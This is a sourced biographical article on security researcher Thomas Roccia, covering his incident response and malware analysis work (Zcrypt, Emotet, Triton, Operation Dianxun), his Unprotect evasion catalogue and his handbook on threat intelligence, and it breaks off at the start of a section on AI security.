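# Thomas Roccia: a security researcher's career from McAfee to Microsoft and AI security

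## Early career and incident response, 2008 to 2018

Thomas Roccia, known online as fr0gger_, is a French security researcher based in Australia. He made his name studying malware, software written to damage, spy on or take over computers, and since 2022 he has also studied attacks on AI systems. He is best known for the Unprotect Project, an open database of the methods malware uses to avoid detection; the illustrated handbook *Visual Threat Intelligence* (2023); and NOVA, an open-source tool that checks prompts sent to AI models against detection rules. NOVA won the 2025 AI hackathon run by SANS, a security training organisation, which also gave Roccia one of its Difference Makers Awards that year. He worked at McAfee from 2015 to 2021, then joined Microsoft, and later founded his own company, SecurityBreak.

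### From IT support to malware analysis

Roccia began his career in July 2008 as an IT technician at Doris Engineering in Paris, where he managed user accounts on Windows servers, looked after the Lotus Notes mail system and helped colleagues and customers with their machines. The dates of his early career come only from his own professional profile, as reproduced in Stackforce's *Thomas Roccia*. McAfee's biography of him confirms his consulting work at the company but gives no dates for it.

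In September 2011 he moved to the Institut Le Val Mandé as system and network security administrator. He worked mostly on infrastructure such as routers, wireless access, server images and permissions. He also built a USB toolkit for repairing machines, recovering data and analyzing viruses, which is the earliest malware work in his profile. The Australian Cyber Conference's 2026 speaker page, *Thomas Roccia*, credits him with more than 15 years of experience, which seems to be counted from around this job rather than from 2008.

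His first full security post was at Crédit Foncier, a lender in the French banking group BPCE, from September 2012 to November 2014. He did penetration testing there, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points. He also examined computers for evidence, analysed malware and wrote a quarterly security report. He then worked as a security analyst at Eva Group, also in Paris, until June 2015.

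He studied through most of these years, presumably while working, since the dates overlap. After a two-year technical diploma in network administration, he took a master's degree in IT security at ESGI, a Paris computing school, between 2011 and 2014. From January to July 2015, he studied reverse engineering at ESIEA, an engineering school.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the processor. Malware authors release only the compiled version, so analysts use reverse engineering to figure out what the program does without the source. They can read the instructions without running them (static analysis), or run the program on an isolated machine and watch what it does (dynamic analysis). Dynamic analysis often involves a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at any step and shows the contents of its memory. Malware authors write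 code to frustrate both approaches, and Roccia founded the Unprotect Project, which catalogues such code, in the same year as the course.

### An incident from first alert to containment

In August 2015, a month after the ESIEA course ended, Roccia joined McAfee, then trading as Intel Security, as a principal consultant in its Foundstone team, which worked for outside clients. He stayed in that role until February 2018. According to McAfee, he did worldwide incident response, malware hunting and penetration testing. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reports that his colleague Ismael Valenzuela had responded to incidents in the United States, Europe and the Middle East during six years on the team.

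Incident response is the work of investigating, containing and repairing a break-in. Roccia later taught the subject at a summer school of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. His slides, *The Hitchhiker Guide to Incident Response and Threat Intelligence* (2019), divide the work into six phases: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned.

Apart from advance preparation, incident response tends to begin with a phone call at a bad time. NCC Group's *The First 72 Hours of an Incident* (2023), an account of a real case at another consultancy, opens at six on a Friday evening, when account managers tell the on-call responder that something large may be coming in. Nobody knows much yet, and Roccia lists what the responder has to establish: how the attacker delivered the malware, which malicious programs are involved, which systems and data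 they have reached, how much damage they have done, how far the attack has got, and when each step happened.

Several of those answers are in the malware, so responders start analyzing it during identification, not after the emergency. In IBM's *Wannacry*, a history of the May 2017 ransomware outbreak, Whitmore, a response lead at a firm other than Roccia's, recalls that getting copies of the malware was one of her first priorities, because a team cannot stop a program until it knows how the program works. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Her team also found that WannaCry's operators could not tell who had paid, so paying could not get the files back.

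Roccia's worked example is NotPetya, a destructive program that posed as ransomware and spread through company networks in June 2017. Paying was useless here too, because the email provider had shut down the address victims needed to confirm a payment, according to an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Roccia's slide has little on identification beyond the words "context collection" and a remark about tension and pressure. The technical work is more visible in containment, where he lists the ways NotPetya moved between machines. EternalBlue attacks a flaw in Windows file sharing, Mimikatz pulls passwords out of a computer's memory, and PsExec and WMIC are legitimate tools that administrators use to run programs on other machines. A team that had only patched the file-sharing flaw would have left the other routes open, because a password stolen from one computer also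 works on a fully patched one. CISA therefore considered both unpatched computers and those on a network shared with an affected organisation to be at risk. Without an analysis of the program, a client could easily have protected the unpatched computers and forgotten the others.

Analysis also turned up a "vaccine", a harmless change to a computer that makes the malware stop when it arrives. Roccia's last entry under containment is "Shutdown services?" Switching off file sharing across a company slows the malware but also stops much of the company's work, and someone has to decide within the hour whether to do it.

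Eradication meant tracing the infection to its entry point, the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc, then rebuilding machines and restoring backups. Finding the entry point has to come first, or the rebuilt machines may be reinfected. During recovery, the team watches the network and servers for signs that any of the infection remains. Afterwards it asks the client what failed and what worked.

Roccia was at Foundstone during both of the large outbreaks of 2017, and his remark about pressure sounds like memory, but he does not say in the talk that he handled a NotPetya case. McAfee credits him with helping customers through "major outbreaks" without naming any, and his entry in the conference database InfoconDB, *Thomas "fr0gger_" Roccia*, does not name the "critical outbreaks" he managed. He likely worked on at least one of the two 2017 outbreaks, though nothing published confirms it.

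### Two pieces of malware taken apart

Client work of this kind is confidential, so Roccia's posts for McAfee's blog are the best record of his analysis from these years. Two of them show what an incident responder can learn from a malware sample.

The earlier one, McAfee's *Zcrypt Expands Reach as ‘Virus Ransomware’*, carries Roccia's name and is dated 8 June 2016. Zcrypt arrived as an email attachment or a fake Adobe Flash Player installer and, unlike most ransomware, copied itself. When it found a removable or network drive, it tried to add an autorun.inf file, which tells Windows to start a program when someone connects the drive.

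Roccia first opened the file, an ordinary installer package, with a simple unzip tool. The package contained a program library, SetCursor.dll, with a false compilation date of 1970 and a description and icon taken from two different legitimate programs. Its authors had scrambled the list of functions that an analyst would normally read first, so Roccia changed a field in the file to make his debugger treat the library as a normal program. He then let it run, watched it write its real contents into memory piece by piece, and copied them out after the last write. The extracted program had a believable compilation date, close to the time of the infections, and a leftover from development included its author's name for it, MyEncrypter2.

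Roccia also worked out the order in which Zcrypt acts on an infected machine. It first sets itself to run after every reboot. It then writes a pair of encryption keys to the disk, registers the machine with a remote server, encrypts the files and displays the ransom note. Near the end, it runs a small script that deletes, among other things, the private key. Roccia's post does not discuss whether the key could be recovered before then, but if it was the one needed for decryption, a responder who halted the machine early enough might have found it still on the disk.

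According to the security firm KnowBe4, the blog MalwareForMe reported Zcrypt on 24 May 2016 and Microsoft issued an alert three days later. Trend Micro's *RANSOM_ZCRYPT.A* classes it as a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, and lists the ransom as 1.2 bitcoin (about $500 at the time), rising to 5 bitcoin after four days. Roccia added a detailed dissection two weeks later, along with a list of traces for defenders to search for.

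Roccia also wrote the second post, McAfee's *Emotet Trojan Acts as Loader, Spreads Automatically*, dated 1 September 2017. Emotet had appeared in 2014 as a trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) that stole banking passwords. The post describes its later use as a loader, a program that mainly brings in other malware. The victim received an email with a link to an Office document. A macro, a small program embedded in the document, started PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, which downloaded Emotet. Emotet then reported the computer's name and running programs to its operators' server and tried to fetch further malware, such as the banking trojan Dridex.

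The operators could also switch on extra modules remotely. One sent spam from the victim's email account, and another guessed passwords on the local network and copied Emotet to shared folders. Roccia thought Emotet's developers had learned this from WannaCry and NotPetya, and he expected more malware to spread inside networks this way. McAfee's *Emotet Downloader Trojan Returns in Force* (2017) reported that the payloads included ransomware by December. For a client, an Emotet infection on one laptop that looks like a stolen bank password may therefore be the start of a much larger attack.

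Much of the post describes how Emotet resisted analysis. It arrived packed (compressed or scrambled) and unpacked itself several times, only in memory. If it detected a debugger, it shut down the process it was about to use. When it requested updates, the server replied with a "404 not found" error, so that an analyst watching the traffic might think the server was dead. Emotet also set a mutex, a named marker that many Windows programs use, to avoid infecting the same machine twice. A defender who knows the marker's name can set the marker in advance as a "vaccine" that keeps the malware out. Emotet defeated this by generating the name from its own filename, which could differ on every machine, so defenders had no single marker to set.

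### From indicators to rules

Both posts end with a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as file fingerprints or domain names, that suggest a system has been attacked. The Emotet list has 34 network addresses and 15 different file fingerprints, along with the folders and registry keys (entries in Windows' settings database) that the malware used. Other companies could search their own logs for these indicators the same day.

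Such lists go out of date quickly. An ordinary file fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if the attacker alters a single byte, and Roccia saw Emotet's server address change in the middle of the campaign. In the ENISA talk, he warned students that attackers can replace their indicators very quickly: "We are not fighting binaries, but attackers with strong motivation". Attackers less readily change their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which are their habitual ways of working.

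Emotet is a good example of this. Police forces took down its network in January 2021, but when it returned that November, its emails again carried Word and Excel files (Duncan, 2021, *Emotet Returns*). A list of server addresses from 2017 would have been of little use by then, but a defender who had learned to distrust emailed Office documents would still have known what to look for.

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, their methods and their targets, collected and analysed so that defenders can act on it. Roccia taught it as a complement to incident response, because each investigation produces evidence that prepares defenders for the next one.

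A YARA rule is a short piece of text that describes patterns in files, used to find and classify malware. It is more general than a single fingerprint but more specific than a general habit. The example below follows the form of a practice rule in Roccia's talk and uses three names from the Zcrypt post. It is harmless because it can only search.

```
rule Zcrypt_Example
{
    strings:
        $a = "MyEncrypter2"
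        $b = "cid.ztxt"
        $c = ".zcrypt"
    condition:
        2 of them
}
```

The first line names the rule. The "strings" section lists three labeled pieces of text to look for: the malware author's name for the program, the name of a file that Zcrypt creates, and the ending it adds to encrypted files. Under the "condition", YARA reports a match if a file contains at least two of the three, so the rule still works if the author changes one of them.

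It is not a good rule. It would probably miss Zcrypt as it arrives by email, because the packaging hides the text, but would have a better chance of detecting the program that Roccia extracted from memory. It would also flag a saved copy of his blog post, which contains the first two names. An analyst could fix the second fault by requiring that the file be a Windows program. To guard against such mistakes, Roccia's procedure for writing rules is to compare several related samples, pick out patterns unique to them, build the rule, and test it on clean files before using it.

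In February 2018 he left consulting to join McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team, where he mainly tracked attackers from one campaign to the next.

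## Threat research at McAfee, 2018 to 2021

As a consultant, Roccia had worked on one client's emergency at a time, whereas the Advanced Threat Research (ATR) team monitored many organisations at once. McAfee's security products sent back records of what they detected on customers' computers. The team checked these records, searched them for signs of organised attackers, and reported its findings to customers. According to McAfee's *Operation Dianxun*, a guide for those customers, the team had researched more than 800 espionage and criminal campaigns by early 2021.

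Roccia joined McAfee as a security researcher and became a senior researcher in March 2021, according to the dates in Stackforce's copy of his profile. He took malware apart, wrote tools in Python, applied machine learning to malware research and spoke to the press. According to his McAfee biography, he also worked with law enforcement agencies. In one post, he described how the team helped police arrest the suspected maker of Rubella and Dryad, tools for building malicious Office macros. Other posts cover Shamoon, which wipes the computers it infects, and the ransomware families Babuk and Cuba.

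His most detailed work from these years concerns Triton, an attack on a petrochemical plant, and Operation Diànxùn, a spying campaign against telecoms companies. He mostly explained other people's findings on Triton, while his own team investigated Diànxùn.

### Triton and the safety controller

A refinery or chemical plant has ordinary controllers that run the process by adjusting valves, pumps and heaters. It also has a safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down if it detects dangerous conditions. If the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit, for instance, the safety controller can stop the flow into it, whatever the ordinary controllers are doing. *HatMan*, an analysis by ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, explains that manufacturers design safety controllers for reliability and predictable failure. These controllers often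 have several main processors and can diagnose their own faults.

Malware on a safety controller can remove a plant's last protection, so that an accident, or a second attack on the ordinary controllers, may end in an explosion or a release of poisonous gas. Attackers could also use it just to shut the plant down, which would be expensive but far less dangerous.

In August 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places the plant in Saudi Arabia. Different investigators separately named the malware Triton, Trisis and HatMan. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex models. In *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems*, Roccia (2018) cites the company's figure of 18,000 plants that use Triconex controllers, including nuclear plants and refineries. Not all of these plants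 were vulnerable to the malware. In *ICS Threat* (2018), his slides for a talk that September, Roccia lists one processor model and a narrow range of software versions as the target.

The attackers moved from the plant's main network to its industrial network, and from there to the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that this was possible because the plant had connected its safety system to its ordinary control system. On the workstation, the attackers ran a program disguised as Trilog, a legitimate Triconex log-collection tool. The disguised program could communicate with the controllers in TriStation, Schneider's proprietary protocol. Roccia inferred that the attackers had taken the time to reverse engineer the product.

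Triton then checked the controller's status and continued only if it was running. Next it uploaded a small piece of code that checked the controller's memory for two expected values. If they were missing, the controller was the wrong kind of target. Otherwise, the code overwrote them with a new value, which also proved that the attackers could run their own instructions on the device. A second program used that value to track its progress while it installed a backdoor that let the attackers read, change and run anything in the controller's memory.

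Triconex controllers have a physical key that staff can turn to prevent reprogramming. According to Roccia, the backdoor was meant to keep working even with the key in that position, though a restart would have removed it.

Investigators never recovered a final program that would have caused physical harm. Roccia thought the attackers might not have had time to launch it. Without that program, nobody can tell from the malware alone whether they wanted to interrupt the plant's operations or destroy it, and he left that question open in his talk.

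The attack failed because a safety controller detected a problem in its own code. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* reports that a failed validation check caused the system to shut the process down safely, which led the owner to investigate and find the malware. Chemical Processing concludes that the attackers triggered the shutdown by accident while trying to reconfigure the system. If their code had passed the check, the backdoor might have gone unnoticed until they used it.

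### What Roccia added

Triton had been public for nine months when Roccia gave his talk. The security companies FireEye and Dragos reported it in December 2017, and the US Department of Homeland Security published its own analysis the following week, as SecurityWeek reported. The security firm Midnight Blue (2018) published a further analysis in January, drawing on those reports and its own study of the malware. At the start of his slides, Roccia credits a joint investigation by the FBI, a US government cybersecurity centre, Schneider Electric and several security companies, including McAfee. There is no public record of what Roccia himself did in that investigation.

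Roccia's team added an alarm based on a script from Nozomi Networks, one of the companies he credits, that imitates a Triconex controller. The team adapted the script to run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, and attached a light and a siren. Legitimate machines have no reason to contact a fake controller, so any connection sets off the alarm, and a display shows the address it came from. The alarm is a sensible idea for a plant with little money for security, but it would miss an intruder who already knew the real controller's address and connected to it directly.

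Roccia was less consistent about how the attackers first got in. In September he marked a theory about phishing (messages that trick people into opening a file or link) "No evidence found!" In November he wrote that the route was still unknown but "likely a phishing attack", citing an investigation he did not name. He may have learned something in between, but he does not explain the change.

Roccia declined to say who was behind the Triton attack, and warned his audience that trying to identify an attacker can lead to false conclusions. CyberX, another company he credits, had thought Iran was probably responsible, but more recent accounts blame Russia. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, attributes Triton to a Russian government body, and BlastWave's *Triton/Trisis Malware Attack (2017)* names the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics.

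### Operation Diànxùn

Attribution was a much larger part of the next case. In March 2021, Roccia and his colleagues Thibault Seret and John Fokker published *Technical Analysis of Operation Diànxùn*, which described a spying campaign against telecoms companies. The campaign probably began with a fake careers website for Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. They stressed that they had no evidence that Huawei knowingly took part.

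The attackers seem to have sent visitors from the careers site to a copy of the official Chinese download page for Adobe Flash Player, at an address spelled "flach" instead of "flash". The program there looked like a Flash installer. When a visitor ran it, it checked the computer's time and location and registered the machine with the attackers' server, sending the names of the computer and its user. It then checked which version of .NET, Microsoft's system for running certain programs, was installed and downloaded a second program to match.

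The second program was a set of tools for getting further into the machine. It looked for a Chinese antivirus product, created scheduled tasks to keep restarting the malware, and could download more backdoors. It could also inject code through the Windows clipboard, a technique the analysis explains with a link to Roccia's Unprotect Project.

Finally, it could install a backdoor from Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that penetration testers use to imitate attackers and that real attackers also use. The backdoor gave the intruders remote control of the computer. Roccia's team extracted its settings and found that it disguised its messages as Amazon product searches, so anyone reading the network logs might have mistaken them for an employee's shopping.

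The report ends with YARA rules that Roccia had written five months earlier. The rule for the fake installer matches only Windows programs smaller than 2,000 kilobytes that contain at least five of nine listed pieces of text. Unlike the Zcrypt example above, it would not flag a saved copy of the report that describes the malware.

### How sure the authors were

Threat intelligence analysts often give a judgement a confidence level to show how well the evidence supports it. Roccia and his co-authors did this for most of their main claims, but they never defined the levels and seem to have used "medium" and "moderate" to mean the same thing. Several of the claims concern RedDelta and Mustang Panda, security companies' names for Chinese hacking groups. The table also draws on *Operation Diànxùn* (Roccia, 2021), the shorter version for McAfee's blog.

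| Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign targeted telecoms companies | High | Detections by McAfee's products; the fake Huawei site; methods like Mustang Panda's |
| RedDelta and Mustang Panda are strongly similar | High | Overlapping tools, servers and methods |
| The attackers lured victims through the fake careers site | Medium | The false installer often contacted the site, but the first step remains unclear |
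| The attackers wanted secrets about 5G | Moderate | The choice of targets and the timing |
| RedDelta and Mustang Panda are the same group | Moderate in the blog post, no level in the full report | Similar TTPs |

The authors could see where the malware had turned up, so they were more certain of the targets than of how the victims had become infected. But McAfee's detections came from its own customers, so a victim that used another company's products would probably not have appeared in them.

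The motive was harder to establish. In Channel Futures' *McAfee*, Roccia said there were at least 23 victims and that most of the organisations where McAfee had detected the malware had expressed concerns about Chinese 5G technology. Several countries had banned Huawei's equipment from their new networks, which would give a Chinese group a reason to spy on these companies. But he also said the team had no evidence that information had been stolen, or of what specific information the attackers wanted. Moderate confidence in the motive seems about right, since it was inferred almost entirely from the list of victims.

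### Why similar methods do not prove who did it

McAfee connected the campaign to RedDelta and Mustang Panda mainly because the attackers' methods resembled those of earlier campaigns, and because Mustang Panda had previously used the same network addresses to deliver malware, including Cobalt Strike.

The earlier attacks had mainly used PlugX, a backdoor common among Chinese groups, but the team found none in Diànxùn. This is only weak evidence against the link, because Recorded Future's *Chinese State-Sponsored Group ‘RedDelta’ Targets the Vatican and Catholic Organizations* (2020) had already reported that both groups used Cobalt Strike.

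Cobalt Strike is also weak evidence for the link. Backdoors made with it contain a number identifying the licence, but Cisco Talos' *Attackers use domain fronting technique* describes a separate campaign in which the number could not identify anyone because it came from a leaked copy that ransomware gangs also used.

A whole pattern of behaviour can also point to the wrong group. Trend Micro's *BIOPASS RAT* describes another campaign from 2021 in which fake Flash installers loaded Cobalt Strike and scheduled tasks kept it running. Trend Micro tentatively linked that campaign to Winnti, but an analyst who relied on those techniques alone could easily have attributed it to Mustang Panda, a different Chinese group.

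Words inside malware are even weaker evidence, because the malware's author can write anything there. The fake Flash installer sent its server an identifying phrase that begins with the Mandarin for "this is a token". A helper program in the same campaign contained a folder name that included "FBIRedTeam". The folder name would not justify blaming the FBI, and the Mandarin phrase calls for the same caution.

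Shared servers are better evidence, since an attacker has to control or rent them. They are still not conclusive, because hosting companies reassign addresses to new customers, and Roccia and his colleagues do not say when Mustang Panda had used these addresses.

Recorded Future had found a more telling connection between RedDelta and Mustang Panda. In September 2019, someone registered a domain linked to Mustang Panda and, three seconds later, one that RedDelta went on to use, giving the name of the same Hong Kong hotel for both. Recorded Future still treated them as separate groups because RedDelta's version of PlugX used different encryption and its way of infecting computers was new.

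Roccia and his co-authors were similarly careful in their conclusion, saying they believed the two groups could be one but "we currently have no further evidence". They expressed high confidence only that the groups resembled each other.

Some press coverage was less careful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Threat Actors Target Global 5G Operators* said both groups were likely behind the campaign, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cyberspies Target Telecom Companies in America, Asia, Europe* simply named Mustang Panda.

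No one appears to have published a challenge to the attribution since. MITRE's *Mustang Panda* (2021), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, listed RedDelta as an associated group as of May 2026 and still cited the McAfee report. MITRE compiles its entries from other organisations' reports, so this is more a sign of acceptance than a new test of the attribution. Recorded Future's *Chinese State-Sponsored RedDelta Targeted Taiwan, Mongolia, and Southeast Asia* (2025) noted that RedDelta "closely overlaps" with what others call Mustang Panda, but continued to track the group as RedDelta.

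Roccia left McAfee in September 2021, six months after his promotion, and joined Microsoft the next month. McAfee had sold its enterprise business to the investment firm Symphony Technology Group that summer. The business became part of a new company, Trellix, in 2022, so his posts on Triton and Diànxùn are now on Trellix's website.

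## The Unprotect Project and the book Visual Threat Intelligence

Roccia's posts for McAfee usually analyzed a single piece of malware or campaign. Alongside this work, he ran the Unprotect Project, which covers malware of all kinds, and in 2023 he published *Visual Threat Intelligence*, a handbook for investigators. Specialists already knew most of the material in both, but Roccia collected and organized it so that other people could use it.

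### A catalogue of malware evasion

Malware evasion covers any method by which malware avoids detection or analysis. In *Understand Malware Evasion Techniques*, his slides for Black Hat Asia, Roccia (2019) said that more than 90% of malware uses at least one such method. He gave no source for the figure, but it is plausible because his definition is wide enough to include any packed program, such as Emotet. He also noted that makers of legitimate software use evasion to protect their intellectual property, so finding one of these methods in a program gives an analyst a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the program is malicious.

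The project began in 2015 as an open wiki. In *Unprotect Project*, a short talk at the Botconf security conference, Roccia (2016) promised "one place to have an overview" of how malware protects itself. *An Overview of Malware Self-Defense and Protection*, an early post he wrote for McAfee, sorts the methods by whether the malware is hiding from security products, automated analysis or a human analyst. Some methods work against all three, so the wiki used seven narrower categories, such as packers and tricks against debuggers. By 2019 Roccia had twelve, including methods of fooling detectors that use machine learning.

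By then the wiki had also become a website that could check a file for common evasion methods, and Roccia had written a Python tool to do the same. The Unprotect Project described that tool as an early prototype, "not perfect nor magic", and limited it to Windows programs. The database can now cover Linux and macOS as well.

Each entry has a name, a category and a general explanation of the technique, with separate notes for each operating system if the details differ. According to the Unprotect Project's *How to Contribute*, contributors can add links to research, example code and detection rules. The rules can be written in YARA, in Sigma, which describes patterns in logs, or in CAPA, which describes what a program can do. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar technique can read how it works, study a small program that performs it, and use a rule to search for other malware that uses it.

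The security company Check Point runs a similar catalogue, Check Point Research's *CPR Evasion Encyclopedia*. It also combines explanations with code and detection advice, but it concentrates on how malware recognises an artificial environment, while Unprotect covers a much wider range of techniques. However, Check Point's entries include possible countermeasures, and Unprotect's template has no field for them, so a defender using Unprotect may learn how to spot a technique without learning how to defeat it.

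Attackers can read Unprotect too, and its code examples should work because contributors must test them before submitting. Roccia argues that publishing these techniques helps defenders detect more malware. His argument is good for techniques already in wide use, but weaker for a new one that few attackers have discovered.

Anyone can contribute through GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. A contributor copies the project's submission folder, adds an entry and asks the team to accept it. The team may ban people who submit someone else's code without credit. Until November 2024, the project did not automatically record who supplied detection rules or extended entries, so its credits may leave out some earlier contributors.

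The guide includes no count of the techniques in the database and describes a complete list as nearly impossible. On GitHub, 134 users had bookmarked the submission folder and 41 had copied it, which gives a rough measure of participation. Copying the folder is only the first step in contributing, so fewer people may have contributed that way.

### A real computer disguised as a virtual one

One of Roccia's McAfee posts used this knowledge of evasion for defence. Analysts often run malware in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. The software that creates it leaves traces, such as files, settings and running programs with recognisable names. Some malware checks for these traces and, if it finds them, stops or behaves harmlessly.

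Roccia proposed planting the same traces on an ordinary computer. McAfee's *Stopping Malware With a Fake Virtual Machine* (2017) presents RocProtect, a small program he wrote to do this. It creates fake settings and files and starts fake programs, which it leaves suspended so they use little computing power. The approach is related to the "vaccine" against NotPetya. The post gives a similar example from an older version of the Locky ransomware, which checked the Windows registry for its own marker.

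Roccia tested RocProtect on malware that he knew checked for virtual machines, and none of it ran. He does not say how many samples he used or which ones. Because he chose malware that makes this check, the test does not show how much of the malware in circulation the program would stop. He acknowledged that RocProtect could not replace a proper security product.

The security company Rapid7 (2013) had released a similar program almost four years earlier, after examining malware that quit when it found a program belonging to VirtualBox, a common tool for running virtual machines. Virus Bulletin's *Program turns anti-analysis tools against the malware* (2013) reported that even Rapid7's researchers did not consider the idea original, and cautioned users against a false sense of security.

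That caution also applies to RocProtect. A malware author can simply remove the check, and has a good reason to, because many companies run their everyday servers on virtual machines and malware that won't run on them misses real victims. But the trick takes a defender very little effort and may still stop older or carelessly written malware.

### A handbook in diagrams

Roccia's *Visual Threat Intelligence* came out on 22 May 2023, while he was working at Microsoft. The Kindle edition has 130 pages. Its Goodreads page lists no publisher, so he may have published it himself.

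The book starts with the basics of threat intelligence and the motives of attackers, then covers methods, tools and famous cases. Help Net Security's *Introducing the book* (2023), a video interview with Roccia, lists YARA, Sigma and MSTICPy (a Microsoft library for security investigations) among the tools. An appendix describes many more free tools.

The cases include Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the 2014 break-in at Sony Pictures. Each has a timeline, a diagram of how the attack worked and a summary in the same standard frameworks, so readers can compare very different attacks point by point.

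Roccia also recounts the two weeks he spent investigating NotPetya in the summer of 2017. He writes that it was the first time he "fully realized the wide-ranging impact of a cyberattack", on people as well as data.

According to the book's description, the diagrams make difficult concepts clearer and help readers remember them. They also suit the subject, because an investigator has to track who used which server against whom, and in what order, and a drawing can show those connections together. Roccia used the same approach on a smaller scale in *Yara cheat sheet*, a single illustrated page that labels the parts of a detection rule.

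### The Diamond Model and MITRE ATT&CK

The Diamond Model describes an intrusion through four elements: the adversary, the adversary's capabilities (malware and methods), the infrastructure (such as servers and domain names) and the victim. Analysts draw these as the corners of a diamond and follow the lines between them from known elements to unknown ones. For example, if they know the address of an attacker's server, they can search other companies' logs for it and may find another victim.

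In Operation Diànxùn, the victims were telecoms companies. The capabilities included the false Flash installer and the Cobalt Strike backdoor, and the infrastructure included the fake Huawei careers site. The adversary was the hardest corner of the diamond to fill, since McAfee's team could only infer it. A diamond does not show how strong such an inference is. For example, the line looks the same whether two groups rented an address a year apart or used it on the same day.

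MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that contains the Mustang Panda entry, divides attackers' behaviour into tactics, their immediate aims, and techniques, the ways they achieve those aims. For example, its entry *Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information* (2017), numbered T1140, covers attackers who bring in a disguised file and restore it on the victim's computer. The entry places the technique under the tactic of stealth, names four operating systems where attackers use it and lists real cases.

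These numbers let two companies tell that they have seen the same behaviour even if they describe it differently. ATT&CK covers attacks from the first break-in to the final damage, while Unprotect covers only evasion and adds working code. A matching list of techniques still does not identify an attacker, as the BIOPASS RAT campaign showed.

### Competing hypotheses

The analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for choosing between explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed it to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible answer and then collecting support for it. The analyst lists the reasonable explanations and the evidence, assesses how badly each piece of evidence conflicts with each explanation, and tentatively accepts the explanation with the least conflict. Heuer focused on conflicts because supporting evidence often fits several explanations equally well. For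 example, many groups of attackers use Cobalt Strike, so its presence alone doesn't identify the attacker.

In an invented case, a manufacturer discovers that someone has copied its design files to an outside server. The investigators consider a criminal gang that wants a ransom, spies working for a foreign government, and an engineer about to join a competitor. They give 0 for no conflict, 1 for some conflict and 2 for a strong conflict.

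| Evidence (invented) | Criminal gang | Foreign spies | Departing engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files left through the engineer's account | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone used the account from a foreign address while the engineer was in the office | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No ransom demand arrived in six weeks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The intruder took only the designs for one unreleased product | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total conflict** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

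The first piece of evidence seems to incriminate the engineer, but it doesn't help investigators choose between the suspects, because a gang or a spy could have stolen the password. Overall, the evidence fits the spies best. Two pieces of evidence point away from the gang, while only the foreign address points away from the engineer. If the engineer had been using a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from another country, the engineer's 2 for that address would become a 0, and the engineer would tie with the spies. The investigators should check this before they accuse or clear anyone.

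The scores are also less exact than they look. Another analyst might give the missing ransom demand a 1, since some gangs sell stolen files without contacting the victim. "Foreign spies" has a perfect score partly because the hypothesis is so vague that very little evidence could contradict it. The table also has no column for a supplier with access to the network, so it couldn't identify one as the culprit.

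### Who the book is for

The technology journalist David Strom recommended *Visual Threat Intelligence* to researchers at every level. In his review, which also appears on Goodreads, he wrote that in many years of covering cybersecurity he had not seen "such a cogent collection in one place" of the famous attacks. Of the book's 63 Goodreads ratings, 56 were four or five stars.

Roccia's conference biography on InfoconDB calls the book a bestseller, without giving sales figures, and reports that it won a bronze Foreword INDIES award in Science & Technology. Foreword Reviews' *Science & Technology (Adult Nonfiction)* defines the category as scientific work and its practical application, and Roccia's handbook fits the practical side. According to Notre Dame Press, which had five finalists of its own, the 2023 awards drew more than 2,400 entries in 55 genres, and librarians and booksellers judged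 the finalists. The prize is therefore better evidence of the book's clarity to non-specialists than of its technical depth. One Goodreads reviewer who read it for the awards called it an easy read, accessible to a broad audience despite its dense subject.

One Goodreads reader found *Visual Threat Intelligence* useful as an introduction or a quick refresher but too short for its price. A buyer quoted on a reseller's page said the book contained decent basic knowledge, "but that's all it is".

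This complaint about depth is a little unfair, since the book's description promises a concise guide and recommends it to people who want a refresher. But the subtitle addresses "threat researchers", and the reseller's description says the book will improve the skills of experienced practitioners as well as beginners. An experienced analyst who bought it could reasonably be disappointed by the chapters on method, though the NotPetya account and the list of tools might still be useful.

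Roccia has continued to make resources for other analysts. He built YARA Toolkit, a platform for working with YARA rules, and presented it at the Hack Sydney and BSides Gold Coast conferences (Roccia, 2024, *Yara Toolkit*). He also mentors people individually, and Stackforce lists this among his core skills, alongside threat intelligence and generative AI.

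## Microsoft, SecurityBreak and the move to AI security

Roccia joined Microsoft in October 2021. Stackforce lists him as a lead senior security researcher there, and in August 2024 the Black Hat security conference listed him in the company's threat intelligence group. He had signed his posts at McAfee, but no public Microsoft report seems to carry his name, so little of his work there is visible from outside. The work from these years that is clearly his own was published outside the company: his book, a training course, conference talks and the NOVA tools.

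SecurityBreak began as a sideline, which Black Hat described in 2024 as an online platform where Roccia showed his projects. SANS now describes it as a company founded by Roccia and dedicated to AI threat intelligence and AI security.

He has probably left Microsoft, but no leaving date is public. Stackforce's copy of his profile, from April 2026, lists the job as current. That October, the Australian Cyber Conference listed him only under SecurityBreak, and SANS writes that he "led threat research at Microsoft and McAfee", which sounds like past work. The conference listing is weak evidence, since Black Hat also listed him under SecurityBreak in 2024, on a page that gave Microsoft as his employer.

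### From using AI to studying its misuse

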